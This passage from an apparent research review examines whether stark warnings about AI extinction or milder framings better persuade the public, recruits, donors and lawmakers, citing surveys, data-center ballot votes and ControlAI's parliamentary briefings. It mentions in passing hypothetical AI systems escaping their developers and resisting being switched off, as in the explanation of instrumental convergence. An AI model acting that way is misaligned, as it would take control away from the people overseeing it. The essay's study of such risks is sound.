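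FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) was a much larger project, with 8,255 Americans, most of them in three survey experiments. Each experiment included a control group that read no message, so unlike the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, it could have detected a backfire. But all the messages were about understanding AI and its biases. One of the project's examples was software that sends more police to neighborhoods where past over-policing has produced many arrests. The results may help campaigners against biased software, but they can't show whether that subject is a good introduction to warnings about extinction.

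The survey experiments also come from a different period. FrameWorks finished them in March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, although it held further interviews in August 2024. Project partners and experts on AI's effects on society advised it on the messages. FrameWorks doesn't name a funder where it describes the research.

One of FrameWorks' smaller findings suggests that a message about nearer harms could even make catastrophe harder to explain. In a pilot survey, people focused less on AI as a conscious being after reading that it is a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. That definition is sensible for explaining a biased hiring program, but people who think of AI as a tool that sorts data may find it harder to believe that an AI system could escape from its developers, even though it would not have to be conscious to do so.

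### Voting against data centers

On November 3, 2026, Americans could act on their dislike of the AI industry by voting on local ballot measures about data centers. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, and voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

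These votes support the claim that people act on harms close to home. They are also better evidence than a message test, because the voters made a real decision. Politicians have reason to pay attention. Pew Research Center found that 61 percent of voters dislike leaders who support building data centers near them, and only 8 percent like such leaders.

Campaigns against superintelligence have achieved nothing comparable. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and drew more than 100,000 signatures. But signing an online statement takes little effort and does not itself change the law.

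The comparison is unfair in one respect, though, because opposing a data center was easier. A resident could vote against it at a polling place she was probably visiting anyway, and a majority in her town was enough to win. Someone who fears superintelligence has no such vote, and one town couldn't stop it. In Witte's terms, the data center campaign gave people much more efficacy. It also concerned a more familiar threat, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more.

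A ban on superintelligence might have done well if it had been on the ballot. In Politico's poll, 48 percent of respondents wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. Early polls often overstate support for ballot measures because the opposing side hasn't started advertising. Still, campaigners who fear extinction may have too few useful actions to ask people to take, as well as too few persuasive messages.

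The November results also show that people can fight hard over a local issue without considering it much when they vote for Congress. In the AP Voter Poll of more than 100,000 midterm voters, about six in ten thought AI would hurt society more than help it, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026).

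### Do stark warnings make people give up?

Fatalists believe that disaster is coming and that nothing can stop it. They may be no more useful to a campaign than people who dismiss the warning. In most experiments on AI warnings, however, they could count as successes, because the experiments measure belief in the danger more than action. At most, some ask about intentions, as Roniger did when she asked readers whether they would look for more information.

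No published experiment seems to have tested whether stark AI warnings cause fatalism. A few indirect signs suggest that they might. For example, Hou and colleagues' Doomsday readers had less confidence in safety testing, and people made less effort after gloomy climate messages, but both results have other possible explanations.

People can be certain of a danger and still try to prevent it, so the 17 percent in Politico's poll who were almost certain about AI's danger may not be "quite fatalistic," as Landymore calls them. Comparing support for a pause across the poll's risk groups would help show whether the most worried had given up.

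People who expect powerful AI don't necessarily accept it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that a majority of Americans thought companies would eventually develop superhuman AI. Yet nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. These groups are large enough that some people must have both expected superhuman AI and supported a pause. The institute campaigns for such measures, so its questions may have encouraged support for them, but that wouldn't explain why people who expected superhuman AI agreed to a pause at all.

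The Argument's poll doesn't show obvious fatalism either. People who thought extinction was likely were about as interested in AI as a political issue as everyone else, or slightly more so. If the belief made people give up, they should have been less interested. The belief may leave most people's priorities unchanged, or it may energize some people and discourage as many others.

People can also feel helpless about more immediate harms. Boston 25 News quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He brings up *The Terminator*, then says of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A leaflet about job losses wouldn't help him much unless it told him what to do. This is one man's comment, but it is similar to the views of people in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups who saw retraining as their own responsibility.

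Researchers could test for fatalism by adding two steps to an ordinary experiment. After people read a warning and rate how likely a disaster is, the researchers would ask whether any law could prevent it, then offer them a short form for writing to their representative. Readers who dismiss the warning would rate a disaster as unlikely, while fatalists would rate it as likely but doubt that any law could prevent it. The form matters because people who say they care may still not act, as the lack of extra donations in the climate megastudy suggests.

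### Does concern spread from nearer harms to catastrophe?

Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy works only if people who are angry about one harm go on to support laws against others. Research on public opinion has found that separate but related worries can add up to a broad demand for new policy. Trippenbach and colleagues call this issue bundling, and they think politicians who hear complaints about chatbots, jobs and misinformation from different groups will want laws that deal with all three. They do not present their comparison with the environmental movement as a prediction.

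Engagious's focus groups provide some support for this. In July, participants backed all six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Several are the kind that people who fear extinction want, such as risk tests and a way to shut down AI in a crisis. Campaigners may therefore be able to win support for these policies without first persuading people that AI could kill everyone.

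Some activists already combine the issues. In September 2026, Common Dreams quoted a speaker who wanted "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction." That month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and he and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined a Washington event where speakers called for a much stronger response to AI. A movement that includes both men could attract people who dislike AI for very different reasons.

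But people can oppose the same thing for different reasons. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that fear of extinction and opposition to data centers are "two distinct channels of opposition." The arguments that opponents cite make this plausible. A resident who votes against a data center because of her water bill gets what she wants if the company builds it in another county, but the AI systems trained there are no less dangerous.

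If hundreds of towns voted the same way, companies might have more trouble getting enough computing power, which could slow AI development. They might also build abroad. Any effect on safety would be accidental. The votes wouldn't show that people had become concerned about extinction, or that they would still object if the industry offered them cheaper electricity.

A campaign could test fairly cheaply whether concern spreads by emailing people who signed a petition against a data center and asking them to sign another for safety tests on advanced AI. It could send the same email to people who signed a petition to save the local library. They would be a better comparison group than the general public, because people who sign one petition are more likely to sign another. If 6 percent of the data center group signed the second petition and only 3 percent of the library group did, that would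 suggest that opposing data centers makes people more receptive to other AI issues. It wouldn't prove this, since some people may have opposed the data center because they already feared AI.

A better test would survey the same people in towns with and without a data center vote, once before the campaign began and again a year later. If support for safety tests rose by 8 points in the towns that voted and by 7 points in the others, the vote would have made little difference, and national news would probably explain most of the increase. Without such a comparison, campaigners could easily credit their work on nearer harms for concern that the Hugging Face attack caused.

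Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that mobilizing people over everyday harms is necessary, though they acknowledge that this strategy could stall at shallow reforms or provoke the industry into dismissing all concern about AI as a moral panic.

An issue like data centers may help turn concern about AI into action without being necessary. Sanders proposed his bill to ban superintelligence before the November votes on data centers, when AI researchers and executives were warning about extinction. Stark warnings have not yet led to a ban, but the votes on data centers haven't led to safety tests for advanced AI either.

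Public support for safety rules will be harder to keep once politicians start to bargain. Suppose the campaigner's jobs leaflet persuades thousands of people to support a law that pays for retraining and also requires safety tests before AI systems are released. AI companies might offer to accept the retraining if Congress drops the tests. Supporters who joined because they feared for their jobs would have little reason to refuse, unless someone had also told them what the tests were for.

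## How framing affects researchers and donors

A research program can fill its places from a tiny share of the people who hear about it, whereas a law needs broad support. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research program on AI in London, takes about 25 fellows at a time. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Much of that growth came from active recruiting.

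Existential risk came last when Trippenbach and colleagues asked the public to rank messages. This matters much less to a recruiter than to a campaigner, because a message that 99 percent of Americans disliked could still appeal to more than three million people.

### The recruiter's calculation

Suppose a recruiter gives a talk to 1,000 students. If she says that AI could kill everyone, 20 of them apply to her program, compared with 5 if she says only that AI needs to become more reliable.

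A speaker choosing between a talk about extinction and a milder one also has to consider the students who don't apply. A student who leaves thinking that AI safety is a cult might later become a professor who warns others away from it. Suppose the extinction talk puts off 700 students and the milder talk 200. If each applicant is worth 100 points to the field, the value of each talk depends on how many points the field loses for each student put off.

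| Cost of each student put off | Value of extinction talk | Value of milder talk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 point | 1,300 | 300 |
| 3 points | −100 | −100 |
| 5 points | −1,500 | −500 |

With these invented numbers, the extinction talk brings in 15 more applicants, worth 1,500 points, and puts off 500 more students. It is the better choice unless each student put off subtracts more than 3 points, and at that level both talks already do more harm than good. The extinction talk is therefore better whenever either talk is worth giving.

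That changes if the two talks attract different people. If those who apply after the extinction talk are only half as useful, perhaps because some are too frightened to work well, the milder talk is better once losing a student subtracts more than 1 point. Applying is also only an early step toward becoming a researcher. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* reports that the organization has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work in the field, which is probably fewer than one in ten.

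The harm from lost goodwill also depends on the audience. A stranger who closes a video in disgust may never think about AI safety again. But if a recruiter annoys half of the 30 professors in a computer science department, she may not be invited back.

80,000 Hours (2025) has tried recruiting through YouTube. Its video about the *AI 2027* scenario had 8.9 million views by December 2025 and brought in about 197,000 subscribers, or one for every 45 views. Some commenters accused the video of fear-mongering, but 97.3 percent of the ratings were positive.

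The video cost about $160,000, including staff time, or 11 cents for each hour that people spent watching. 80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The equivalent of an hour of reading therefore cost between 33 cents and $33. The range is so wide partly because the organization doesn't have good data on who watches or whether they change what they do.

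80,000 Hours started with a story because it thought a video directly explaining why AI might pose an existential risk would depend more on viewers already trusting the channel. A commenter had the opposite intuition, that a story full of specific predictions requires more trust than a general argument. The channel has since made a video that goes through the whole argument, based on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It also tried harder to make clear what viewers could do next, so even if the newer video recruited more people, the reason might be the clearer next steps rather than the direct argument.

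A recruiter could test the two approaches by sending different invitations to randomly chosen people on a mailing list. If the true application rates were 2 percent and 0.5 percent, she would need only about 860 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The 80,000 Hours newsletter goes to 500,000 people, but they already take an interest in the subject, so the result might not apply to students who have never heard of AI safety.

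### What people say they like

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, has run three pilot studies on how the public reacts to different descriptions of this kind of work. It was also interested in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others. Many people who work on AI risk entered the field through that movement.

Rethink Priorities asked roughly 1,400 American adults how much they liked movements that promote giving resources to various causes. It wrote a moderate and a more controversial description of each cause, and showed each person one of the two at random. The moderate description of AI work was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The more controversial one was about preventing possible threats from advanced AI, "which could threaten the extinction of humanity."

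People generally liked the controversial descriptions less. The gap was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, but there seemed to be no gap for climate change or pandemics. Rethink Priorities didn't name AI as an example of either pattern, so the extinction wording may have made AI somewhat less popular, but probably reduced its popularity less than the controversial wording did for factory farming.

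For pandemics, people liked the controversial description, which warned of "the destruction of humanity," as much as the moderate one, so mentioning the end of humanity doesn't always put people off. Rethink Priorities suggests that COVID-19 may have made such a warning sound less alarmist. If so, the Hugging Face attack may since have had a similar effect on warnings about AI.

Besides being less severe, the moderate AI description gives research and regulation as the remedy, while the extinction one only says that people are working to prevent the threat. People who preferred the moderate description might have disliked the mention of extinction, or they might have wanted to know what the movement would do.

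In another study, about 2,100 American adults saw a set of names for the work, a set of descriptions, or both. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description, which mentioned pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous technologies that put civilization at risk. Most names did worse without a description, mainly because more people gave a neutral answer, which suggests they didn't know what the names meant. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well even on its own.

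"Longtermism" did worst in every version. Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future, potentially thousands of years away, is a key moral priority. Many advocates have used it to explain why extinction would be so bad, since it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

The third study asked about 1,200 British adults to rate causes and movements from 1 to 7, after reading a description of each.

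| Cause or movement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 |
| Effective giving | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | 4.75 |

Rethink Priorities estimates that about 78 percent of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, 61 percent would rate it above effective giving, and only 51 percent would rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction.

These results would have surprised many people who follow the subject. Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets on its findings, and traders favored the wrong answer in four of them. For example, traders expected British adults to prefer effective giving to AI safety. People who recruit for a cause may misjudge what appeals to outsiders, just as forecasters misjudged how climate skeptics would react to news articles.

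However, the studies measured liking, but a recruiter wants people to join or give. Even in the British survey, the causes people liked best were not always the ones they most wanted to learn about. Pandemic preparedness was one of the best-liked causes but did relatively poorly as a topic to learn about, possibly because people felt they had heard enough about pandemics. The British participants also rated every item side by side, whereas a student usually sees a single poster.

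According to Manifund's *Testing responses to “effective altruism”, “longtermism”, “existential risk” etc*, Rethink Priorities found that messages containing the phrase "doing good better" consistently did worse than those without it, and replicated the result. It next planned to compare messages about AI with messages about effective altruism in general.

### What recruits should hear first

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argues that recruiters should stop opening with moral philosophy. He thinks it is enough to convince someone that AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction in their lifetime, or that engineered or natural diseases have at least a 0.1 percent chance. The person doesn't need to believe that people born in a million years matter as much as people alive today.

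Nanda's main reason is that each extra claim can lose more listeners. Suppose 30 of 100 students accept that AI could cause extinction, and 60 percent of those also accept longtermism. A recruiter who treats both claims as essential ends up with 18 students instead of 30, losing 12 who would have worked on the problem out of concern for their own lives.

A program officer at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, made a similar case in 2023. The officer said that many recruiters had come to the subject through philosophy and might assume that what convinced them would convince everyone. The officer thought many capable people would find effective altruism too abstract or demanding but would readily work to stop a technology from killing their families. The officer also thought it a little dishonest to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to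 work on one particular risk.

Critics of effective altruism have made that accusation much more harshly. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* quotes Gleiberman, who argues that the movement used global poverty as an uncontroversial public face while its leaders cared more about existential risk. Whether or not this is fair, the recruiter's milder talk could also lose her goodwill if students who liked it later feel misled.

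One reply to Nanda is that people who join only because the risk is high may leave if it falls. A researcher who joined because she put the chance of extinction at 20 percent might quit when new safety methods bring her estimate down to 1 percent. Someone who cares about all future generations would still think 1 percent far too high.

Another reply is that the most important work may change. In the early 2010s, effective altruists mostly promoted charities that help the world's poorest people. If they had told recruits that some charities were extremely effective without explaining how to compare causes, the movement might have taken much longer to notice AI. Recruits who hear only about extinction could similarly be slow to notice the next problem.

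Nanda accepts that this is a real concern but thinks the trade-off is worthwhile. He is also talking only about introductions, and would still want people to learn later how to compare causes for themselves.

Appealing to a recruit's fear for his own life could also backfire. If he hears that AI might either kill him or cure aging, he may decide that a small risk of death is worth taking and go to work on building AI faster. This seems less likely if he thinks the risk is high, but recruiters can't control his estimate.

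A commenter on Nanda's post raised the more practical objection that an important problem isn't enough without a good plan to improve it. Many people in the field think some work described as AI safety doesn't reduce the danger, and that careless work could increase it. The commenter's objection is close to Witte's point about response efficacy. A student who believes in the danger may do nothing if they see no useful job, or may do harm by taking the wrong job.

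These replies matter more for some jobs than for others. If a programmer spends two years building tests for dangerous AI behavior, it makes little difference whether she worries about her children or about the year 3000. Reasons matter much more for the person who decides which tests to fund, because she has to notice when the priorities change.

The strongest evidence for Nanda's view comes from MIT, where organizers reported that their AI safety programs received about five times as many applications as their effective altruism programs, despite similar levels of outreach. The ratio was even higher among students with relevant backgrounds. But some students may have applied because AI is interesting or good for their careers, and the comparison doesn't show whether organizers should mention extinction.

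Nanda and many of his critics agree that AI could kill everyone. They disagree about how much philosophy to explain alongside that warning, so the dispute is only partly about stark messages. By 2025, 80,000 Hours had narrowed its focus to helping AI development go well, which suggests that recruiters were moving in Nanda's direction.

Recruiters still use both stark and mild language. Pivotal opens its 2026 advertisement by saying that AI "may be the most consequential technology humanity builds," without mentioning extinction. Lens Academy built an introductory course around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a comment on *Reflections on Lens Academy*, the academy's founder wrote of being "pretty happy" with the course so far. Neither organization has shown that its approach works better.

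### Researchers who already build AI

People who already work in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI, are harder to persuade than students because they have their own views on what AI can do. There are also few enough of them that annoying many would leave recruiters with too few people to approach.

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate several texts and talks introducing AI risk. They chose the researchers at random from people who had published papers at three major conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each introduction, and how informative it was.

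Participants preferred a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, followed by a recorded talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, another researcher. Reports by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people in effective altruism tend to admire, were the least popular. In their comments, participants asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical arguments, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fear.

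That seems to support milder messages, but several commenters pointed out that Steinhardt's posts hardly discuss existential risk. Researchers may have liked them because they contained little to disagree with, in which case an article on an unrelated topic might have won. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, but would come away from Gates's talk knowing the basic arguments for catastrophe.

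The talk also shows that researchers don't always reject material about extinction. Gates spent all of it on existential risk and on making AI do what people intend, and it still tied for second. It covered what other machine learning researchers think of these arguments, so it may have addressed the audience's objections. Participants knew that Gates was running the survey, which could have made them more generous, although Gates says they were happy to criticize.

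The authors' status could explain some of the ranking. Another commenter suggested showing researchers the same texts with the names swapped. If Carlsmith's report did much better with a famous researcher's name on it, who wrote a text would matter more than how stark it was.

Starting gently may also be worthwhile even if the first text changes nobody's mind. A researcher who spends a few months thinking about how AI systems pursue unintended goals might come to worry about extinction on her own. Or she might settle on a related problem that has little to do with extinction, and the recruiter would count her as a success.

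Field's survey suggests that many AI experts don't know the arguments about AI risk. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. A third were similarly unfamiliar with the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI reliably pursue what people want.

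Experts who knew less were also less worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

If he is right, recruiters should explain more and worry less about tone. But knowing about instrumental convergence was only weakly correlated with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks (−0.23, or about 5 percent of the variation). The causation may also run the other way, with worry leading people to read about AI safety. And about 9 percent of the experts were safety researchers, who knew the terms and worried far more than the others. Even a group that small could produce much of a correlation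 this weak.

The readings Field randomly assigned had no clear effect, but a passage that takes less than five minutes to read can't replace months of study. Participants found an excerpt by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, the most convincing. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Expert-backed arguments seemed to do slightly better than alarming scenarios, but the differences weren't significant.

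Recruiters may not need to convince researchers that the danger is as great as the warnings claim. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43 percent thought that people overstate them. An expert who thinks the danger is exaggerated might still work on it if offered an interesting problem.

Long conversations may influence researchers more than short readings do. In early 2022, an interviewer discussed AI risk with 97 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to major conferences. The interviewer presented arguments that highly intelligent systems would not do exactly what their designers intended and would resist being shut down. Five or six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work.

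This is one of the few results about what researchers did rather than what they liked. But it had no comparison group, and the researchers were reporting their own behavior to the project that had interviewed them. None of the ten experts in the audience at Soares's Harvard talk raised their estimate of the risk, though their estimates were already high.

The interviewer also asked some of the researchers about working on AI alignment. Thirteen of the 55 who answered were potentially interested, but almost all of those said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Others thought they lacked the right skills or that it wasn't their job. Researchers who already accept the warning may therefore need a specific problem they can start on soon more than another article about extinction.

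Even people who want to work in AI safety can struggle to enter the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) describes interviews with professionals, averaging 15 years' experience, who called it the most complicated career change they had ever made. If the field turns away many such people, a more persuasive message would mostly lead to more rejected applications.

No recent survey seems to show which messages first drew people into AI safety. Such a survey would help, but it would miss people who heard the same messages and stayed away. Most of the evidence on researchers dates from before 2026. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and fewer would probably agree now.

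### Donors

Donors are even less like the general public, because a few of them give most of the money. One person who gives $10 million contributes as much as 100,000 people who give $100 each. A message that persuades that one person and offends the rest of the audience could therefore raise more than one that everybody likes.

No published experiment seems to have compared stark and mild appeals for donations to reduce the risk from AI or any other cause of human extinction. The climate megastudy found that none of its messages increased donations, but it didn't test appeals about AI.

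Working with FarmKind, a fundraising organization, Rethink Priorities tested donation appeals for farmed animals in a survey of about 5,600 American adults. The appeals modestly increased people's belief that donating makes a difference, but didn't reliably lead more of them to ask for more information. An appeal about AI could likewise convince people that the cause is worthwhile without raising any money.

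Stark messages may also make a gift seem too small to matter. In a 1997 experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, people favored a program that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more strongly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They seem to have responded to the share of the problem that the program would solve.

Preventing extinction scores very poorly by that measure. Suppose spending $100 million would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point, and every dollar helps equally. A $100 gift would lower the chance by one in 100 million. A donor might reasonably feel that her gift makes no difference.

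With 8 billion people alive today, however, even that tiny chance means the gift saves 80 lives on average. Few charities could promise nearly as much. The same stark message might therefore attract a donor who thinks in averages and discourage one who wants to see a result. The figures are invented, and nobody knows how much a dollar lowers the risk, so a skeptical donor could dismiss the calculation.

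A charity could try to appeal to both donors by describing the full danger and then asking for something small and complete, such as a month's rent for a research fellow. This would apply Witte's model to fundraising. Researchers could test this approach by sending half of a charity's supporters an appeal with the specific request and the other half one without it, then comparing how much each group gave.

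Large funders face the same uncertainty after they give. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter, notes that some of the harms these funders worry about lie in the future, which limits how well they can learn which strategies work. A malaria charity can count deaths before and after it hands out nets, but if humanity survives to 2050, a funder of AI safety won't know whether its grants helped. Such donors depend heavily on arguments and on people they trust, so a speaker who exaggerates could do lasting damage.

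One major funder's wording has moved closer to what the public prefers. In 2022, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had a team for "Longtermist EA Community Growth." By April 2024 it was making similar grants under the heading "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building," according to a record on Longterm Wiki. One of these grants gave Rethink Priorities $88,240 to test how people react to such terms.

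Rethink Priorities had its first results that August, so they can't be the reason for the new name, although "global catastrophic risk" had done better than "existential risk" in its earlier message tests. A funder also has other reasons to choose a broader name. A program on global catastrophic risks can fund work on a pandemic that would kill a hundred million people, without anyone having to argue that it could kill everyone.

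## How framing affects lawmakers and partner institutions

A lawmaker who joins a campaign may have to defend its exact words in public, whereas a funder can choose a broad name for its grants. ControlAI has the most complete record of how lawmakers respond to warnings that AI could cause extinction. From late 2024 to mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of Britain's national and devolved parliaments, usually with a colleague, and about one in three agreed to support the campaign publicly. By January 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 200 parliamentarians in several countries and had more than 110 supporters in Britain. Andrea Miotti puts the British success rate at about one in two.

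### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI's outreach usually starts with an email to a lawmaker it has had no contact with. García Martínez offered each one a 45-minute briefing. She first looked for parliamentarians with an interest in AI, but this was slow, and more of those without a known interest accepted than she had expected. She kept writing to people who didn't reply, and some later thanked her for persisting. At the briefing, she asked lawmakers to sign a statement and suggest a colleague she could meet. ControlAI then encourages its supporters to speak publicly and act in Parliament.

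In March 2026 one supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government refused. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely become law without government support.

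García Martínez learned to begin by showing lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction and the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed it, rather than by giving her own opinion. When a campaigner says "AI poses an extinction risk," the lawmaker will probably ask how, and García Martínez felt she lacked the authority to answer convincingly. If lawmakers suspected the executives of hype, she pointed to Hinton and to employees who had given up money to speak out.

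She also found that lawmakers won't discuss an argument they can't repeat. She gave them short phrases such as "AI is grown, not built," meaning that developers train an AI system instead of programming its abilities line by line. She also compared AI with bridges and medicines, which must meet safety standards before anyone uses them.

The objections she describes sound more like ordinary doubt than fear. One staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and a parliamentarian assumed a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. So each briefing combined a stark claim with trusted names, an explanation and a remedy. The briefings' success is at least as much evidence that the speaker and the remedy matter as it is evidence that plain speaking works.

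### What the lawmakers signed

The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a ..." The second praises specialized AI for boosting growth, innovation and public services, then warns that superintelligent AI systems "would compromise national and global security." The third says that Britain can enjoy the benefits with less risk if the government keeps its promise to pass binding rules for the most advanced AI.

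A lawmaker who signs the statement agrees that eminent people have called extinction a risk, which is true whether or not they are right. She doesn't herself claim that AI could kill everyone. Her own warning is about security, and she asks the government only to keep a promise. The statement is therefore milder than the briefing, and some lawmakers might have signed it after hearing only about security.

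The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is starker, citing warnings of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war" and calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. Comparing how many lawmakers signed in each country wouldn't show the effect of the wording, because the two parliaments differ in many other ways.

### How much credit the stark pitch deserves

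In May 2026, a Torchbearer Community member writing as lgonza, together with a co-author, estimated that 48.5 percent of British lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The estimate is only loosely independent, because Torchbearer works with ControlAI, some ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer, and much of the data came from ControlAI. Both writers disclose this conflict of interest.

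They count 125 supporters and more than 160 meetings. If there were 160 meetings, all with lawmakers who had not yet signed, 48.5 percent of those lawmakers would be about 78 people. The other 47 or so supporters must have signed by email or before their meeting began, so a full briefing can't explain their support.

The success rate also seems to have risen. If about 23 of the first 70 lawmakers signed, then about 55 of the next 90 did, or 61 percent. ControlAI may have improved its pitch, but some of the first 70 may also have signed later, and each new name on the list probably made signing feel safer.

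The 48.5 percent also covers only lawmakers who chose to meet ControlAI. The result is still more impressive than one from a hand-picked list, because ControlAI wrote to all British lawmakers and left existing supporters out of the calculation.

Signing also carries little political risk. About half of the 93 supporters at Westminster sit in the House of Lords, so they never face voters. ControlAI's best answer to this objection is that more than 70 lawmakers who support it went on to ask the prime minister to ban superintelligence, a much bolder step than signing the original statement. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, describes another supporter's plan to press for binding rules.

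Events may have moved opinion too. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, could explain some of the support for the ban in September, but not the 125 signatures, which were counted two months before the disclosure. AI was also improving throughout the campaign, and other groups were contacting lawmakers. Westminster Brief quotes an MP who thanked two people from PauseAI for help preparing for a debate in December 2025.

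lgonza and the co-author compared how fast ControlAI and eight other British campaigns recruited supporters. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, while ControlAI added about 94 a year. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, while ControlAI had about 46 after 16 months. The People's Pledge had a popular cause and well-connected leaders, so ControlAI's record is still good for a small group with no contacts.

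None of those campaigns gave lawmakers a milder warning about AI, so the comparison can't show what such a warning would have achieved. ControlAI has disproved the prediction that lawmakers would never sign a statement that mentions extinction, but it hasn't shown that mentioning extinction wins over more lawmakers than talking about security would.

The signatures have not yet changed the law. lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 through 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. However, Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was considering narrower measures on national security. ControlAI could argue that its demand for a ban made those measures look moderate, though the government might have considered them anyway.

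### How lawmakers talk about superintelligence

Some lawmakers now warn about AI as starkly as campaigners do. At a June 2025 hearing of a US House committee on China, Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now." Representative Dusty Johnson suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members," as quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause on AI development and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

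Some politicians who warn about AI also say they are not hostile to it or alarmist. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records a peer saying "I am no Luddite when it comes to AI" and praising its benefits before turning to superintelligence. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham told a committee of lawmakers on November 30 that AI could outrun human control, but added that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist. Both gave the warning even though they seem to have thought that a stark one could harm their reputations.

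Framing the warning as a security issue is also a common way to make it sound respectable. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that Sobel's bill defines superintelligence partly by its ability to seriously damage the United Kingdom's security. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects broad support in the United States for protecting AI models from Chinese theft and tightening export controls on chips. A senator can vote for either measure without believing that AI could cause human extinction, but a company could comply with both and still build an AI system it can't control.

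Congress is also considering broader laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would set up a regulator to test advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Fear of extinction, cyberattacks or both could lead lawmakers to support these, so the proposals don't show which warning persuaded lawmakers.

### From "safety" to "security"

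In February 2025, Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, became the AI Security Institute. That June, the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that the US body kept more or less the same main role, including its voluntary agreements with companies.

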